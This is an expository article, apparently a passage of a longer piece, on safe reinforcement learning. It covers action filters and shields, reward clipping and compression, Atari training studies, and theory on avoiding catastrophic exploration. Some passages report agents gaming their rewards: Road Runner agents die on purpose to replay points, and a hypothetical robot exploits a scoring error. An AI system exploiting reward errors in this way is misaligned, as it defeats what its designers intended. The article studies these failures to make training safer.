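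Stricter safety filters account for more of an action's later consequences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) counts an action as safe only if some policy could keep the system within its limits forever afterwards. The filter replaces any other action with the nearest safe one. This would stop the car from reaching 30 metres per second so close to the wall, and it guarantees safety both during and after training. But the designer has to supply the set of safe actions for every state, which takes detailed knowledge of how the machine behaves.

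Filtering also makes learning harder. In the server room, proposed cuts of 0.6 and 0.9 would both become 0.25 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn that 0.6 was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. To counter it, designers who use a hard filter often put a penalty back into the reward, in proportion to how much the filter changed the action. The size of this penalty matters much less than it would without a filter, because the filter still blocks the dangerous action if the penalty is too small.

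A shield works in a similar way but usually blocks actions outright. Early shields checked each action against rules written in formal logic, which required a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey) instead trains a shield during exploration. The shield learns from each violation which actions are unsafe in which states, and when it predicts another violation, it prompts the agent to choose a different action.

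A robot that has to get past a volcanic crater to reach treasure illustrates the advantage of a shield over penalties. The best route takes four moves and passes right next to the crater. After falling in a few times, a penalised robot may settle on a safer route of eight moves. A shield can block the one fatal move beside the crater and leave the short route open.

A shield that learns this way starts out untrained, so it can't prevent the first fall. It is also fairly permissive. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, it blocks an action only if the predicted chance of a violation reaches a threshold, set between 85 and 100 percent depending on the task. If the shield keeps rejecting the agent's proposed actions, the agent eventually carries out the first one anyway. Dey and colleagues report fewer failures during training than with penalties alone, but a shield with these rules suits tasks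 where some failures are acceptable.

### Harm during training on current benchmarks

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, tried to reduce violations without any advance knowledge of the machine. Their agent learns to earn reward and ignores safety. A second network, the regulator, multiplies each part of the agent's action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It learns to minimise:

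βQ_C(s, ρa) − λ log ρ

Q_C is the predicted future cost, and the logarithm keeps the regulator from scaling actions down to zero. If the predicted cost is proportional to the size of the action, the best scaling factor is λ/(βc), where c is the predicted cost of the full action. With the settings that Dawood and colleagues prefer, β = 10 and λ = 0.0015, the regulator scales an action with a predicted cost of 0.001 down to 15 percent of its size.

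They measured total cost during training on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which a simulated robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. The table compares SAC-Reg, one version of their method, with PID Lagrangian and with Safety Editor, which trains a second agent to rewrite unsafe actions.

| Task | PID Lagrangian: training cost relative to SAC-Reg | SAC-Reg's return compared with PID Lagrangian | Safety Editor: training cost relative to SAC-Reg | SAC-Reg's return compared with Safety Editor |
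|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 39 times | +2,733% | 16 times | +334% |
| HalfCheetah | 28 times | +304% | 1.7 times | +564% |
| Swimmer | 21 times | +32% | 1.8 times | −10% |
| Walker2d | 19 times | +376% | 0.5 times | +195% |
| Humanoid | 5.5 times | +713% | 1.9 times | +1,852% |

The comparison with PID Lagrangian probably exaggerates the benefit of the regulator. The version tested uses PPO, which learns only from fresh data and often needs many more steps than SAC, the algorithm behind SAC-Reg. Safety Editor is a fairer comparison because it also uses SAC, and the difference in cost is much smaller on every task except Ant. On Walker2d, Safety Editor caused about half as much harm as SAC-Reg. The results are averages of only three runs.

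SAC-Reg doesn't eliminate violations either. In a test of its robustness to noise, an agent with no added noise had a total cost of 6 after 100,000 steps and 412 after a million. With the most noise, the total was 849. Speed limits also suit the method because smaller actions usually mean lower speeds, but a car that has to brake hard to avoid a pedestrian would be less safe if the regulator weakened the braking. Dawood and colleagues leave to future work harms that don't grow with the size of the action.

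### Can a large penalty do the same?

Defenders of penalties can point out that the multiplier method also uses a penalty. Once λ settles, the agent maximises reward minus a fixed penalty for harm, and a designer who knew the final value of λ could have put that penalty in the reward from the start. Gao and colleagues mention ROSARL, which drops the separate limit and looks for the smallest penalties that keep the agent out of unsafe states.

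A large enough penalty also guarantees that the best policy will rarely cause a catastrophe. Suppose one policy never causes a catastrophe, and no other policy can earn more than R in additional reward per attempt, before penalties. If the penalty for a catastrophe is P, a policy that causes one with probability p loses pP on average. It can be better than the safe policy only if pP is less than R, so the best policy has a chance of catastrophe of at most R/P. If R is 100 and P is 100,000, that limit is one in 1,000. The designer only needs to know an upper limit on what the agent could gain by taking risks, not the exact exchange rate between reward and safety.

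The guarantee holds only if total reward has a known limit and the penalty applies to every catastrophe. The agent must also find the best policy, which is difficult when one rare outcome is a thousand times larger than everything else it learns from. Finally, discounting must not shrink the penalty too much. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a penalty of 100,000 that comes a thousand steps later counts for only about 4. A limit on discounted cost has the same weakness.

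Reward clipping breaks the guarantee because it sets P to 1. R/P is then 100, which rules nothing out, and the designer can't correct this by choosing a larger penalty. A constrained method avoids the problem as long as the designer clips only the rewards, not the costs.

A constraint does give the designer much finer control than a fixed penalty when some harm is acceptable, such as scrapes and minor collisions. No fixed penalty makes the warehouse robot drive fast exactly one sixth of the time. Below a critical penalty the robot always drives fast, above it the robot never does, and at that penalty both choices give the same expected reward.

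For catastrophes, a large fixed penalty can be safer than an adjustable one, because it applies in full from the first step. The multiplier on an adjustable penalty usually starts near zero (Gao and colleagues start theirs at 0.001) and rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. But Dalal and colleagues point out that even with a carefully designed penalty, an agent has to break the rules enough times for the penalty to affect its estimates.

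## Does clipping prevent catastrophic actions or hide their cost?

Clipping limits both false rewards that might lure an agent into danger and real penalties that would keep it out. Its effect on safety therefore depends on which of these the agent encounters. When the penalty is real, clipping can make an agent accept an accident rate about 50 times as high as it would under the designer's unclipped rewards.

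### A safe route and a risky one

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes. The safe route always pays 0.5. The risky route usually pays 1, but with probability p the robot has an accident and gets −100 instead. On average, the risky route pays:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p

The risky route's average reward falls below the safe route's 0.5 once the accident probability p passes 0.5/101, or about 0.5 percent. A robot that has learned both averages correctly will take the risky route only if accidents happen on fewer than about one trip in 200.

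If the designer clips rewards to the range from −1 to +1, the accident counts as −1 and the average becomes 1 − 2p. The safe route then has the higher average only if p is above 25 percent. With p at 5 percent, the robot takes the risky route and has about 50 accidents in 1,000 trips. Its true total is about −4,050, while the safe route would have earned 500. But its clipped total is 900, so the robot can't detect its mistake from the rewards it learns from.

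More data won't correct this, because the robot has already estimated the clipped average accurately. A larger penalty won't help either, because clipping would reduce that to −1 too.

Clipping also changes how the robot responds to its first accident. Suppose the robot estimates the value of the risky route at 1, has a learning rate of 0.1 and always takes the route with the higher estimate. Without clipping, one accident lowers its estimate to −9.1, and it never takes that route again. With clipping, one accident lowers the estimate only to 0.8, and it would take three in a row to bring it below 0.5.

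By contrast, the original Atari rule, which keeps only the sign of each reward, raises the safe route's 0.5 to 1, so the robot prefers that route however rare accidents are. This happens only because the safe route's reward is positive. If the safe option were to stay parked for a reward of 0, the same rule would make the robot accept any accident rate below 50 percent, compared with about 1 percent under the true rewards.

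### When an accident ends the attempt

Clipping shrinks the penalty for an accident but not the future rewards that the robot loses if the accident ends its run. Suppose the robot makes one trip per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Taking the safe route forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. With clipping, a single trip on the risky route is equally good when:

1 − 2p + 0.99 × (1 − p) × 50 = 50

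The robot accepts an accident rate of about 1 percent, far below the 25 percent it accepts when it can continue after an accident. The full penalty would lower this to 0.3 percent, so clipping still triples the accepted rate.

Atari researchers rely on this effect, perhaps unintentionally. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot et al., 2018) points out that most researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life. This makes the agent averse to risk, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. An agent with clipped rewards can therefore learn to avoid dying even if the game deducts no points for it.

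The protection covers only the agent's own future rewards. Injuring a pedestrian doesn't reduce a robot's future rewards unless someone stops the robot. The effect also reverses when ordinary steps have negative rewards. If a fall ended the attempt in the cliff-walking task, an agent with clipped rewards would do best to step off the edge immediately, for a total reward of −1 instead of the −13 it would get by walking to the goal.

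### A false reward and a one-sided limit

Suppose the robot can do its intended task, which always earns a reward of 1, or exploit a scoring error, which earns 1,000 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. Exploiting the error earns 10 on average, so the robot does that. If rewards are clipped at 1, the average falls to 0.01, and the robot does its intended task instead.

A reward cap of 1 also reduces the false 1,000 to 1 but leaves the −100 for an accident unchanged, so the robot chooses correctly in both examples. The cap also works when both problems occur on the same route, for example when the risky route gives a reward of 1 on 94 percent of trips, causes an accident on 5 percent and triggers the scoring error on 1 percent.

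| Option | Alternative pays | Average with true or false rewards untouched | With clipping | With a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route, 5% accidents | 0.5 | −4.05 | 0.90 | −4.05 |
| Scoring error | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Risky route with both | 0.5 | 5.94 | 0.90 | −4.05 |

In the last case, the robot takes the risky route without clipping because the false reward outweighs the accidents. It still takes that route with clipping, which stops both the false reward and the accidents from affecting its choice. Only the cap makes the robot take the safe route.

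A cap has to be close to the largest reward that intended behaviour can earn. With a cap of 100, the scoring error would earn exactly as much as the intended work, and with any higher cap it would earn more. In tasks where real successes are rare, a cap low enough to block the error may also make the robot ignore those successes. A cap also doesn't limit false penalties, so if a faulty sensor reports −1,000 on the safe route, the robot may switch to the risky one.

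A cap also can't stop agents from exploiting a false reward that stays under it and can be repeated. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects points while running from a coyote. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die on purpose at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level, where they earn points faster than on the second. A cap doesn't prevent this because each of those points is an ordinary reward.

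At least one well-known training system has used the opposite of a cap. *IMPALA* (2018) describes "optimistic asymmetric clipping" for a set of tasks in a 3D simulator called DeepMind Lab:

0.3 × min(tanh(r), 0) + 5 × max(tanh(r), 0)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, so the formula turns a reward of +100 into +5 and a penalty of −100 into −0.3. In the two-route example, the robot would take the risky route as long as accidents happened on fewer than 36 percent of trips. The formula would still protect it from the scoring error, since the false 1,000 also becomes 5.

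Although a cap does better in both examples, designers clip penalties because large penalties destabilise neural networks just as large rewards do. A designer who wants to keep the −100 penalty needs another way to control the reward scale.

### What clipping does to play in Atari games

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) looked for such a method in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* and, in the process, examined how clipping affects an agent's behaviour. They note that earlier work on deep Q-networks hadn't discussed this, so theirs appears to be the first study of it.

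Van Hasselt and colleagues use Ms. Pac-Man as their main example. Eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far fewer, but with clipping each counts as 1. The agent therefore maximises only how often it scores and has no reason to prefer ghosts to pellets. When they removed the clipping and controlled the scale in another way, the agent learned to hunt ghosts.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, rescales the values that the network has to learn. If Y is the value the network should have predicted, Pop-Art trains it on:

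(Y − μ) / σ

Here μ is a running average of recent values and σ is their standard deviation. After each new value, the program updates them:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

The designer picks β, which sets how quickly the scale adapts. Changing μ and σ would normally alter all the network's predictions, including those that were already correct. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so every prediction stays the same once converted back to the original units.

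Suppose the values so far have averaged 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 0.01. A penalty of −100 raises σ to about 10.1, and the network trains on −9.94 instead of −100. No normalized value can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, which is 9.95 here, so even a penalty of −1,000,000 would become about −9.95. This limits how sharply a single penalty can change the network, much as clipping does. But the network can still learn that the penalty was −100, because the program multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ.

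Rescaling also leaves the comparison between routes unchanged. Subtracting one number from every reward and dividing by another affects both averages equally, so the safe route still has the higher average once p passes 0.5 percent. However, small differences become harder to learn. The gap between rewards of 0.5 and 1 shrinks from one unit on the network's scale before the accident to 0.05 immediately afterwards, and it grows again only as σ falls.

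Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art by training a small network to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into ordinary numbers. Once in every thousand examples, the right answer was instead 65,535. Ordinary training could handle these spikes only with a learning rate so low that it made almost no progress between them. Rescaling the targets allowed faster learning but disrupted the other predictions after each spike. Pop-Art also adjusts the last layer, which reduced the errors considerably.

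They then trained agents on 57 Atari games. Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the network's updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could have suited them all. Clipping reduced this to a factor of nearly 10,000, and Pop-Art to less than 100. The table shows some of the final scores.

| Game | With clipping | With Pop-Art, no clipping | Human |
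|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |
| Skiing | −9,022 | −13,585 | −4,337 |

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Relative to human scores, its median advantage was only 0.4 percent. Its mean advantage was 34 percent, because it scored far higher on a few games.

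Training on the true rewards did not always lead to better play. In Time Pilot, the agent with Pop-Art learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The agent with clipping ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues call this strategy safer, and it scored more in the long run. They attribute the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which led the agents to consider only the next dozen or so seconds.

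In Time Pilot, clipping made an agent more cautious by removing a large reward that was worth less than it looked. This shows that clipping changes what an agent tries to do. However, van Hasselt and colleagues measured the scores of trained agents rather than lives lost during training, so their results don't show how clipping affects the number of accidents an agent has while learning.

### Compressing rewards instead of cutting them off

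Another approach is to shrink large values gradually, so that −100 still counts for more than −10. Pohlen and colleagues apply this function to the value that the network has to learn, which combines the reward with the estimated value of the next state:

h(z) = sign(z) × (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

It turns −100 into −10.05, +1 into 0.42 and +0.5 into 0.23. They introduced it because clipping can change which policies are best.

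Pohlen and colleagues prove that the compression never changes the best policy when actions have certain outcomes. In that case, the function only relabels the values and keeps them in the same order. The two-route example has uncertain outcomes, so the proof doesn't apply. The network learns the average of the compressed values, which is:

0.42 × (1 − p) − 10.05p

The robot switches to the safe route when the risky route's expected compressed reward falls below 0.23, at a p of about 1.9 percent. It therefore accepts an accident risk almost four times as high as it would with the true rewards. Compression reduces the weight of a rare disaster because it shrinks −100 by a factor of ten but +1 by a factor of little more than two.

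For uncertain outcomes, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that learning converges if the discount factor is small enough, possibly to the wrong values. With their constants, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.02. They used 0.999 and left the question to future work.

With the compression, and with recorded human play to help exploration, their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games. Replacing the compression with Pop-Art made the agent significantly worse on the games they compared. They suggest this happened because the recordings exposed the network to very large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art had adjusted its scale.

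The symmetric logarithm, or symlog, compresses more strongly:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use the symlog function, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged but turns −100 into −4.62. They use it in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a designed sequence of lessons.

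A network that learns only the average symlog of its rewards would underestimate the risk in the two-route example. With accidents on 5 percent of trips, the risky route's average symlog is 0.43, which converts back to about 0.53 in ordinary units. The robot therefore prefers the risky route, even though that route's true average reward is −4.05.

DreamerV3 avoids this for rewards and returns, which can be uncertain, by predicting probabilities over a row of fixed values called bins. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The program then averages the bins in ordinary units, weighting each by its probability. For example, a weight of 0.51 on a bin at −53.6 and 0.49 on the neighbouring bin at −147.4 represents a reward of about −100.

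The network's errors depend only on these probabilities, not on the bins' values. A penalty of −100 therefore disturbs training no more than a penalty of −1, but it still counts in full when the agent compares routes. Some risk remains because the agent has to estimate small probabilities accurately. If it estimates a 1 percent chance of an accident as only 0.4 percent, it will value the risky route at about 0.6 and take it.

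DreamerV3 also rescales returns before it adjusts its policy. It divides them by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if the gap is smaller. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because one extreme return could otherwise shrink all the rest. This also helps safety. If accidents happen on 1 percent of trips, their returns fall below the 5th percentile and don't affect the divisor, so the −100 keeps its full weight.

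The next table compares these methods on the two-route example, assuming that the robot learns every average perfectly and that an accident doesn't end the attempt.

| Treatment of rewards | What the network learns from for −100 | Accident rate above which the robot takes the safe route |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | 0.5% |
| Reward cap of 1 | −100 | 0.5% |
| Pop-Art | −9.94, converted back to −100 | 0.5% |
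| DreamerV3's bins | Probabilities that average to −100 | 0.5% |
| Square-root compression | −10.05 | 1.9% |
| Symlog with a plain average | −4.62 | 5.4% |
| Clipping to −1 and +1 | −1 | 25% |
| IMPALA's asymmetric clipping | −0.3 | 36% |

Many recent research agents use DreamerV3's methods. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) uses bins with symlog for both rewards and values. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) uses a similar method for values and scales returns by percentiles on Atari. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats DreamerV3 as representative of agents that learn inside a model.

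*Horizon Imagination* (2026) instead trains its value estimates on the plain symlog of returns, and reports that this works robustly across reward scales. In the example, this version undervalues rare disasters. The agent adjusts its policy using returns in ordinary units, so an accident during imagined practice still carries a large penalty. The distortion comes from the value estimates, which stand in for the returns after the practice ends.

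### When the full penalty is too small

Removing the clip restores only the penalty the designer chose, which may itself be far too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. One of its checks uses the calculation from the two-route example to find the crash rate at which a risky choice and a safe one have the same expected reward under a given reward function, then compares that rate with one people would accept.

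Most of the reward functions tested failed. Even under the most cautious one, a crash rate about 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers would be acceptable. A designer can do this check before training, and it works equally well on clipped rewards. For the delivery robot, it would immediately reveal the 25 percent figure.

### Counting accidents with clipping on and off

The calculations so far assume that agents learn perfectly, which neural networks don't. The best test would be to train the same agent with and without clipping and count its accidents, but a search found no such experiment.

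The work of Saunders and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They trained agents on three Atari games and counted one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. With no safety measures, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

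One group of agents received a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues note, such a large penalty was impossible because the training program clipped all rewards to ±1.

The penalties reduced the number of catastrophes, but the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games, including Pong and Road Runner, where the penalties were applied in full. In Pong, the cause was forgetting, much as Lipton and colleagues had found. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

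This comparison is not a fair test of clipping, because the game with clipped rewards also had a different learning algorithm and kind of catastrophe. But it does show that clipping is not the only reason agents repeat accidents. Saunders and colleagues also used a human overseer's decisions to train a program to block dangerous actions. The program prevented every catastrophe in Space Invaders despite the clipped rewards.

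Two other experiments varied penalties without testing clipping. In Dalal and colleagues' study of safety layers, agents without a penalty accumulated more violations during training on the easier ball tasks than agents with one. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compared several penalty settings, with and without a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The violation rate during training was between 67 and 83 percent without the filter and about 0.2 percent with it, so the filter made far more difference than the size of the penalty. Larger penalties did reduce violations when the trained agents ran without the filter.

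A direct test could limit rewards and penalties separately. Researchers would train agents with no limit, a limit on rewards only, a limit on penalties only, and limits on both. Every agent would need Pop-Art or DreamerV3's bins to control the scale. Otherwise, the agents without clipping might have more accidents because their networks learned badly, which would make clipping look safer than it is.

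The two-route task would make a good starting point because it gives clear predictions. If accidents happen on 0.1 percent of trips along the risky route, every agent should take it, and at 40 percent every agent should take the safe one. At 5 percent, only the agents with clipped penalties should still take the risky route, and each of them would have about 500 accidents over 10,000 trips.

A separate program should count the accidents, so that the count doesn't depend on the rewards. It should record the first accident separately, because a penalty can't deter an agent that has never received it. Researchers could then add the scoring error to the risky route to test whether clipping the top of the reward range prevents accidents. They could repeat the test with accidents that end the attempt.

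The same test on a harder task, such as Road Runner, would show whether the size of the penalty still matters once agents can forget. If agents with full penalties had almost as many accidents as agents with clipped ones, forgetting would be the more urgent problem, and removing the clip would make training only slightly safer.

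## Can an agent learn what is catastrophic without trying it?

An agent that learns only from its own experience discovers that an action is fatal by taking it. To find out without taking the action, it needs outside information, such as a known limit on how quickly things can go wrong or advice from a person it can ask. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what such information can achieve, which depends heavily on how complicated the agent's environment is.

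### Two unmarked doors

Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. One leads to a charging station, where the robot will earn a high reward forever, and the other to a lift shaft. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Let q be the probability that the robot opens the left door first. If the shaft is on the left, the robot falls with probability q, and if the shaft is on the right, it falls with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so whatever q is, the robot has at least a 50 percent chance of falling in one of the two buildings. Lowering epsilon may delay the choice but doesn't improve the odds. An optimistic robot opens a door immediately, while a pessimistic one stays in the corridor and never reaches the charging station.

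*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a version in which one action has unlimited positive reward and the other has unlimited negative reward. If the doors are worth +M and −M, the wrong choice yields 2M less reward than the right one, so the expected loss in the worse building is at least M. Because M can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no limit. A floor plan would solve the problem, but no strategy for deciding when to explore can replace it.

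### How most guarantees avoid the problem

Most proofs that a learning algorithm works assume that no single mistake can be catastrophic. In bandit problems, theorists usually assume that rewards stay within a fixed range. If rewards are always between −1 and +1, a wrong choice reduces the reward by at most 2, so a hundred wrong choices reduce the total by at most 200, which hardly matters over a million rounds. When actions affect later states, theorists usually also assume that the agent is regularly reset or that it can find a way back from every state, a property called ergodicity.

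Clipping makes the recorded rewards satisfy the first assumption. Suppose an algorithm tries a bad action 20 times before it gives up on it. With rewards clipped to the range from −1 to +1, the recorded loss is at most 40, and a theorem about recorded rewards still holds. But if the action drives a robot off a quay, and losing each robot is equivalent to losing 10,000 units of reward, the real loss is about 200,000. Clipping also doesn't provide a reset or a way back. A robot stuck at the bottom of a lift shaft may receive a reward of 0 at every step, which is within the clipped range.

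The methods for heavy-tailed rewards don't require rewards to fall within a fixed range, but they still require each action to have a finite average reward. Liaw and Plaut point out that this is enough for an agent to explore without regard to risk and still succeed in theory, because the expected loss from trying any action once is finite.

### An agent that must try everything

Dropping these assumptions while still demanding that the agent eventually behave optimally leads to a much worse result. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are certain to become optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Formally, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible return must shrink to zero:

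V\*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0

This requirement is weak because, like some versions of regret, it measures the agent's performance only from its present position, so an agent at the bottom of the lift shaft satisfies it.

Suppose such an agent has driven into a river ten times, with bad results each time, and never does so again. Now imagine a second world that is identical until the eleventh attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it never makes the eleventh attempt in the second world either, and it stays below the optimum. But its guarantee of optimality covers the second world too, so it must drive into the river an eleventh time. The same argument then applies to the twelfth attempt.

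Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent must carry out every computable plan, for any finite number of steps, infinitely often from every situation that keeps recurring. Their proof assumes that the true environment doesn't settle into near-maximum rewards. If it did, the agent would have nothing better to look for.

Some of those plans are fatal. If each attempt at a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1 percent, 5,000 attempts leave less than a 1 percent chance of survival, and the chance goes to zero as the attempts continue. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that acts in the real world and can no longer harm itself has probably lost many useful abilities too.

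The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen, and it doesn't apply to most agents in use, because they have no such guarantee. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 1/t, for example, can miss something that it could observe only at increasingly rare moments. The theorem is better read as a warning to designers that if they require an agent to discover every possible improvement, it cannot also avoid every possible disaster.

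An agent that weighs the expected benefit of each experiment can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 percent chance that the change never happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so the agent tries it. After a failure at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 0.5. Because it has stopped exploring, it will miss the better reward if the change comes at step 200.

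### Declining to act

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round, it observes a situation x, described by n numbers. It can then abstain, which means doing nothing for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit.

The agent has outside information that the existing policy has a positive reward in a familiar situation, x = 0, and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations. A situation at distance 3 from the familiar one therefore has an expected reward of at least −3L. This rules out a sudden drop like the lift shaft behind an ordinary door.

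Suppose a delivery drone has to decide each day whether to fly, and x measures how far conditions are from a calm day. The distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Flying pays 1 minus the distance. Half of all first flights lose only 1, but the average distance is:

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit, so a drone that always flies on the first day has an infinite expected loss. Liaw and Plaut prove that whenever the average distance is infinite, any algorithm that always commits in the first round can also have an infinite expected loss. The proof also covers algorithms that commit with some fixed probability, or that first abstain for a fixed number of rounds.

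Real weather has physical limits, so the infinite loss is an idealisation. If the average distance were 5 and L were 1, one careless flight would have an expected loss of less than 5. In practice, the drone should check the conditions before deciding whether to experiment, which epsilon-greedy doesn't do.

Caution can fail too. Suppose L is 1, there are T rounds, and every situation is at distance T. The existing policy might earn a reward of 1 everywhere, or it might earn 1 − T at that distance. Over 1,000 rounds, a drone that never flies loses 1,000 if the policy is good, and a drone that flies even once loses at least 999 if the policy is bad. Either way, the average loss per round can stay close to 1 no matter how many rounds there are. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can avoid this when all situations are so unfamiliar.

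Their own algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small boxes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). In each box, it keeps committing until this total falls below zero:

average reward so far + margin for sampling error + L√n × side length

The last term allows for differences within the box. The algorithm is therefore pessimistic about distant situations but optimistic about nearby ones, where a mistake is tolerable. With a million rounds, situations described by a single number, and L set to 1, the radius is 13.8 and each box is 0.01 wide. The lowest expected reward the drone can get while flying is about −13.8.

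Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), where n is how many numbers describe the situation, plus a term for the rounds spent outside the trusted region. For a million rounds, T^((n+1)/(n+2)) is 10,000 when n is 1 and about 316,000 when n is 10. The average regret per round still goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations, but a drone that relied on a camera image with thousands of pixels would hardly benefit.

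Liaw and Plaut's algorithm must be given L and the amount of noise in the rewards, and each situation must come independently from the same distribution. It also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a drone on the ground has but a car in the fast lane of a motorway doesn't. The algorithm assumes only that harm grows at a limited rate, while methods that use a baseline policy with known slack generally assume that the harm in any one step is limited.

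Which mistakes are tolerable also depends on how long the agent expects to operate. A drone with 1,000 rounds left stays within a radius of 6.9, but one with a million goes out to 13.8 because it has more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is irreparable for every number of rounds T. Their algorithm keeps losses small relative to the length of the task, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone will never crash.

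### Asking a mentor

A mentor can warn the agent about a danger without anyone experiencing it. Plaut and colleagues studied how often the agent has to consult a mentor, and first proved that doing so only rarely is not enough in general.

Suppose the situation is a number between 0 and 1, which the proof divides into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions never causes a catastrophe, and knowing which one is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in another. The wrong action has at most a 0.005 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 0.0025 percent on average. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks its mentor 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would have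 caused none. In the worst case, any algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that it can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of limited complexity, which rules out an independent answer for each section. They also assume what they call local generalization:

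|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the current round. If the mentor has shown that an action is right in one situation, the same action is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action in a similar enough situation. If so, it usually acts on its own. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. A wrong prediction adds little risk because the agent acts on it only when the same action was right in a similar situation. If the two situations are 0.001 apart and L is 1, the mistake adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe.

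The original algorithm and a 2025 one by Plaut and colleagues balance safety and independence differently. The table shows the main terms of their guarantees for a million rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures show scale and are not predictions of results.

| Numbers describing the situation | Algorithm | Share of rounds in which the agent asks | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor |
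|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 2025 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2024 | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 2025 | 53% | 53% |

All these figures approach zero as the number of rounds grows, but very slowly when the situation is complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe the situation, the 2025 algorithm would need about 10⁴⁴ rounds to bring the asking rate down to 1 percent. These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need to ask far less often, but the theorems don't guarantee that.

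The more important advance in the 2025 work is a guarantee about reward. An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, so Plaut and colleagues also compared its total reward with the mentor's. They proved that the agent's average shortfall and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero in a world with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

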